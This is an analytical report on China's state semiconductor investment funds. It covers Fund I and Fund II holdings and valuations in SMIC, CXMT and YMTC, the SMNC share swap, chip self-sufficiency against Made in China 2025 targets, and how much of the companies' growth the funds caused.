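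| Fund I, billion yuan | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 206.0 | 233.5 |
| Liabilities | 21.3 | 35.1 |
| Equity (assets minus liabilities) | 184.7 | 198.3 |
| Revenue | 23.2 | 33.1 |
| Net profit | 18.3 | 26.6 |

At the end of 2024, Fund I's equity was about 60 billion yuan more than the 138.7 billion it had raised, if its 40 billion of preference shares count as equity. They probably do, because the fund's liabilities are less than 40 billion.

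Most of this surplus probably came from gains on stakes that Fund I had not yet sold. The fund lists almost all its assets as current, which suggests that it records its stakes at market value and counts increases in share prices as revenue. It also had 22.9 billion yuan of long-term liabilities. If these are taxes due when it sells its stakes, they imply unrealised gains of about 91 billion yuan at China's standard 25 percent rate, enough to account for the whole surplus.

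Some money did go back to the shareholders. Fund I earned 26.6 billion yuan in 2024, but its equity rose by only 13.6 billion. The difference is almost exactly 13 billion, a round number that looks like a dividend. Financing activities used only 3.0 billion yuan of cash that year, so the fund seems to have still owed most of the dividend at year-end. With the 18 billion yuan capital cut in 2025, payouts to shareholders would come to 31 billion yuan, or 22 percent of the money raised.

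Fund II made a small loss in 2025. Its largest gain came the year after.

### What Fund I has sold

Nobody seems to have published a total for Fund I's sales. In 2024, the fund had a net inflow of 16.4 billion yuan from investing activities. This is a rough minimum for its sales that year, because purchases reduce the figure, though dividends from its companies may inflate it.

Fund I cut its stake in the packaging company Tongfu from 11.72 percent to 5.00 percent, and it has also sold shares in the chip designer VeriSilicon. Any further sales of Tongfu shares may be harder to see, because Chinese rules require only shareholders with 5 percent or more to report changes in their holdings.

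Fund I has also been reducing its older holding in SMIC. In November 2025 it held 382.9 million of SMIC's Hong Kong shares. By 23 June 2026 it held 225.0 million, 41 percent fewer, according to SMIC's notice on the completion of the SMNC deal. Fund II kept all of its 127.5 million Shanghai-listed SMIC shares over the same period.

### Trading a factory for shares

In June 2026 SMIC bought out the other owners of SMNC, its Beijing subsidiary, and paid them in new shares. Fund I gave up its 32 percent stake for 357.3 million SMIC shares:

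357.3 million × 74.20 yuan = 26.5 billion yuan

Fund I had paid about 10 billion yuan for the stake between 2016 and 2019, so it got back about 2.6 times its money. Given the dates of its payments, that is a return of 11 to 12 percent a year, before any dividends.

About four fifths of the gain comes from the valuation. SMNC's book value was 41.8 billion yuan, of which Fund I's share was 13.4 billion. The appraisers valued SMNC at 82.9 billion, nearly double its book value, by comparing it with similar companies. No outside buyer paid cash at that valuation. On the other hand, SMIC issued the shares at a 20 percent discount to their average price over the 120 trading days before the September 2025 board announcement. At that average, 92.75 yuan, Fund I's new shares would have been worth 33.1 billion.

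Fund I cannot sell the new shares until June 2027, so the exchange has not yet turned its paper gain into cash. However, shares in a listed company are much easier to sell than a one-third stake in a factory.

Cao (2026), in the South China Morning Post, calls the deal the largest merger or acquisition on the Star Market, the Shanghai exchange's technology board, and treats it as a sign that Beijing still relies on the Big Fund to finance expansion. But SMIC received no new money, so the deal doesn't fit that interpretation well. Cao also ranks Fund I as SMIC's third-largest shareholder. Fund I reported a combined Shanghai and Hong Kong stake of 6.80 percent in its own notice (国家集成电路产业投资基金, 2026), which makes it the second-largest, excluding the nominee company that holds Hong Kong shares for other investors.

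### CXMT, and why 207 billion yuan is not cash

CXMT listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026 at 8.66 yuan a share and closed at 49 yuan that day. On 4 December the price was 39.30 yuan. Fund II owned 5.256 billion shares, or 7.74 percent of the company, according to the shareholder list reported in 每日经济新闻's *多方资金加仓长鑫科技* (2026).

5.256 billion × 39.30 yuan = 206.6 billion yuan

Fund II probably paid between 5 and 14 billion yuan for these shares. The stake is now worth slightly more than the fund's entire registered capital of 204.15 billion yuan, but it would be worth less than that if the share price fell below 38.84 yuan, and in late November the price was about 37.50 yuan.

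Chinese company law bars investors from selling shares they held before a listing for at least a year after it, so Fund II can't sell until July 2027 at the earliest. The shareholder list supports this, as the largest holder of freely tradable shares had only 101 million on 2 December.

Even without the lock-up, the market would struggle to absorb the stake. CXMT began trading with 4.503 billion freely tradable shares, 6.73 percent of the total, according to *A股市值“新王”诞生，长鑫科技上市首日十大看点* (魏, 2026). Fund II alone owns more shares than that. The whole company is valued at the price of this small float, and that price could fall quickly after a large sale or when other investors' lock-ups end.

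Fund II's stake in CXMT lost 51 billion yuan in value between the close of the first day of trading and 4 December, several times what the fund had paid for the stake. Seven foreign institutions sold at least 233 million shares between the end of September and 19 November, according to 凤凰网's *长鑫科技披露最新股东持股数据，多家QFII撤退、公募险资补位* (2026). By early December, some foreign investors were back among the largest holders of tradable shares. CXMT plans to buy back 2.5 to 5 billion yuan of its shares, which is small compared with its market value of about 2.7 trillion yuan.

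The value of the stakes depends most on memory prices. CXMT lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024, then made 1.9 billion in 2025 and 132 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its gross margin in the third quarter was 89.5 percent, extraordinary for a manufacturer of a standard product. According to Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026), AI servers need about ten times as much DRAM as ordinary ones.

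At the December price, CXMT is worth about 14 times the profit that one broker forecasts for 2026. That looks cheap unless margins return to normal. 郑's *长鑫科技上市首日市值登顶A股，盘中市值约等于2个茅台* (2026) collects industry forecasts that supply will stay tight through 2027 and ease from 2028, and CXMT warns in its prospectus that a downturn could bring losses again. Fund II may therefore have only a short time to sell at boom prices.

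### YMTC and the total

YMTC has not listed. In August 2026 Shanghai's exchange accepted its application to raise 33 billion yuan (TechNode, *NAND maker YMTC’s RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted*, 2026), and on 3 September it sent the company its first questions (IT之家, *长江存储科创板 IPO 审核状态变更为“已问询”，距受理仅 9 个工作日*, 2026). In early November the company told staff that it had paused the plan, at a time when regulators were approving fewer share issues and the market was falling, according to media reports cited by 中金在线 (*传长存控股暂缓上交所科创板IPO 原计划集资330亿元*, 2026).

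The funds' YMTC stakes therefore have no market price. Fund I, with 11.97 percent, would recover its 19 billion yuan if YMTC were worth about 160 billion. Fund II, with 11.38 percent, would recover its investment at about 115 billion. Both valuations look low compared with CXMT's market value, but YMTC makes a different product and public investors have not yet valued it.

| Stake | Fund | Cost, billion yuan | Value, billion yuan | Price used |
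|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC shares received for SMNC | I | about 10 | 26.5 | Issue price, 74.20 yuan |
| YMTC, 11.97% | I | about 19 | unknown | Unlisted |
| CXMT, 7.74% | II | 5 to 14 | 207 | Market, 4 December 2026 |
| YMTC, 11.38% | II | about 13 | unknown | Unlisted |
| SMIC's Shanghai shares | II | about 3.5, if bought at the 2020 listing | 9.5 | 74.20 yuan, for comparison |

The best figure for Fund I as a whole is still its equity of 198.3 billion yuan at the end of 2024, or about 180 billion after the later capital cut. Neither number reflects changes in chip share prices since 2024. Fund II's portfolio might be worth around 300 billion yuan, based on the cautious estimate of 105 billion invested by the end of 2025 but with CXMT valued at its market price instead of its cost. CXMT would account for two thirds of that total.

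### Measured against the targets

China's 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, aimed for the country to supply 40 percent of its core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Commentators usually apply these targets to chips.

China missed the first target by a wide margin. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, produced about 16 percent of the chips sold there in 2020. Chinese-owned companies supplied only about 6 percent. The difference matters for judging the Big Fund because a Korean company's plant in China raises the 16 percent figure without making the country less dependent on foreign firms.

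A more recent estimate, from the broker Zhongtai Securities, puts China's self-sufficiency in DRAM at about 23 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as reported in 魏's *长鑫科技首日创下多项纪录，加速重构全球存储竞争版图* (2026). The calculation divides CXMT's share of world sales, 8 percent, by China's share of world demand, 34 percent. It assumes CXMT sells only in China, so it probably overstates self-sufficiency a little. DRAM alone can't establish the figure for all chips, but self-sufficiency there was only a third of the 2025 target even with a national champion, so China almost certainly missed that target too.

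The companies have still come a long way:

- CXMT's share of the world DRAM market rose from 3 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later. Samsung had 38 percent, SK Hynix 29 and Micron 22.
- YMTC ranked third in the world by NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026 but fifth by revenue, according to 财新网's *长江存储出货量份额全球第三 闪存二季度同比增长5倍* (2026). It sells mostly to makers of consumer devices and has less of the more expensive data-centre business.
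- SMIC's revenue grew by 49 percent between 2023 and 2025, to 67.3 billion yuan. Its return on equity was just 3.4 percent in 2025.

SMNC is a good example of what the money paid for. The plant makes chips on mature processes, including 40 and 28 nanometres. It ran at full capacity in the first eight months of 2025, but the average price it charged per wafer had fallen 8 percent since 2023. It also bought more of its silicon wafers from Chinese suppliers, which helped reduce the price it paid for each one.

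### The machines

Chinese chipmakers now buy many of their machines from domestic suppliers. 财联社's *长鑫科技首日市值登顶A股，背后中国科技产业天团陪跑* (2026) lists Chinese companies that supply CXMT with machines for etching, thin-film deposition, heat treatment, cleaning, polishing and inspection. The list includes AMEC and Naura, which the Big Fund helped to create.

It includes no Chinese lithography machine. Lithography projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and for fine patterns chipmakers rely mainly on the Dutch company ASML. Export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Money alone has not closed this gap, which also limits what the funds' investments in factories can achieve, because most of the spending on a new plant goes to equipment. CXMT plans to spend 29.5 billion yuan from its listing on three projects, including 22.1 billion on buying and installing machines.

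### How much of this was the fund's doing

The study of Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2019 is the most direct attempt to isolate the fund's effect. It found that innovation spending rose at large firms, but this is weak evidence because spending is an input, and the fund deliberately chose such firms, which may have been about to spend more anyway. The sample also ends before CXMT listed, and YMTC still hasn't, so the study provides little evidence about the two memory makers that the case for the fund now largely depends on.

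Supporters argue that the fund supplied long-term money when other investors would not. The best evidence is from 2023, when Fund II committed more than 27 billion yuan to YMTC and to CXMT's affiliate Changxin Xinqiao, even though CXMT lost almost twice its revenue that year and the United States had recently tightened its export controls. A private fund with a fixed closing date would have found those commitments hard to justify. SMIC's accounts show that it also relies on this kind of money. In 2025 its operations brought in 20.1 billion yuan of cash, while it spent a net 42.1 billion on investment. Outside investors in its subsidiaries, many of them state funds, owned 95.5 billion of the group's 246.4 billion yuan of equity.

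YMTC had no product when Fund I first invested in it, which is strong evidence against the usual objection that state funds avoid risk and invest late. CXMT partly supports the objection, since Fund II seems to have invested about five years after Hefei, when the company already had products to sell.

Critics also say that the fund displaces private investors. It did not keep them out of CXMT, where Alibaba, Xiaomi, Midea and several venture capital firms held shares before the listing. The criticism is more plausible for Fund I's purchases of shares in companies that were already listed, such as Sanan, because they could have tried to sell new shares to the public.

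Fund I mostly chose companies that already led their segments, so it is harder to answer the objection that the fund backed firms that would have grown anyway. A leading packaging company with paying customers might have raised the money through a bank loan or a share issue. A memory maker facing years of losses probably needed state money, but not necessarily from the Big Fund. Hefei's role at CXMT shows that a determined city government could provide much of it.

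Memory prices explain more of the recent success than either side tends to acknowledge. CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about 8.2 times that of a year earlier, while its market share rose 2.7 times, from 3 to 8 percent. The remaining factor of about three came from growth in the world market, and most of that must be higher prices, since the industry cannot triple its output in a year. Without the boom, CXMT would still be a growing company with a larger market share, but its profits would be modest and Fund II's stake would be worth a fraction of 207 billion yuan.

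Export controls hold back Chinese output by depriving plants of machines, but they also give Chinese customers a strong reason to buy from SMIC, CXMT, Naura and AMEC, even where a foreign product is better. Much of the equipment makers' growth since 2022 probably comes from this demand. The fund made sure that there were Chinese factories and suppliers able to take the orders, and it did this best where it had invested before the controls began.
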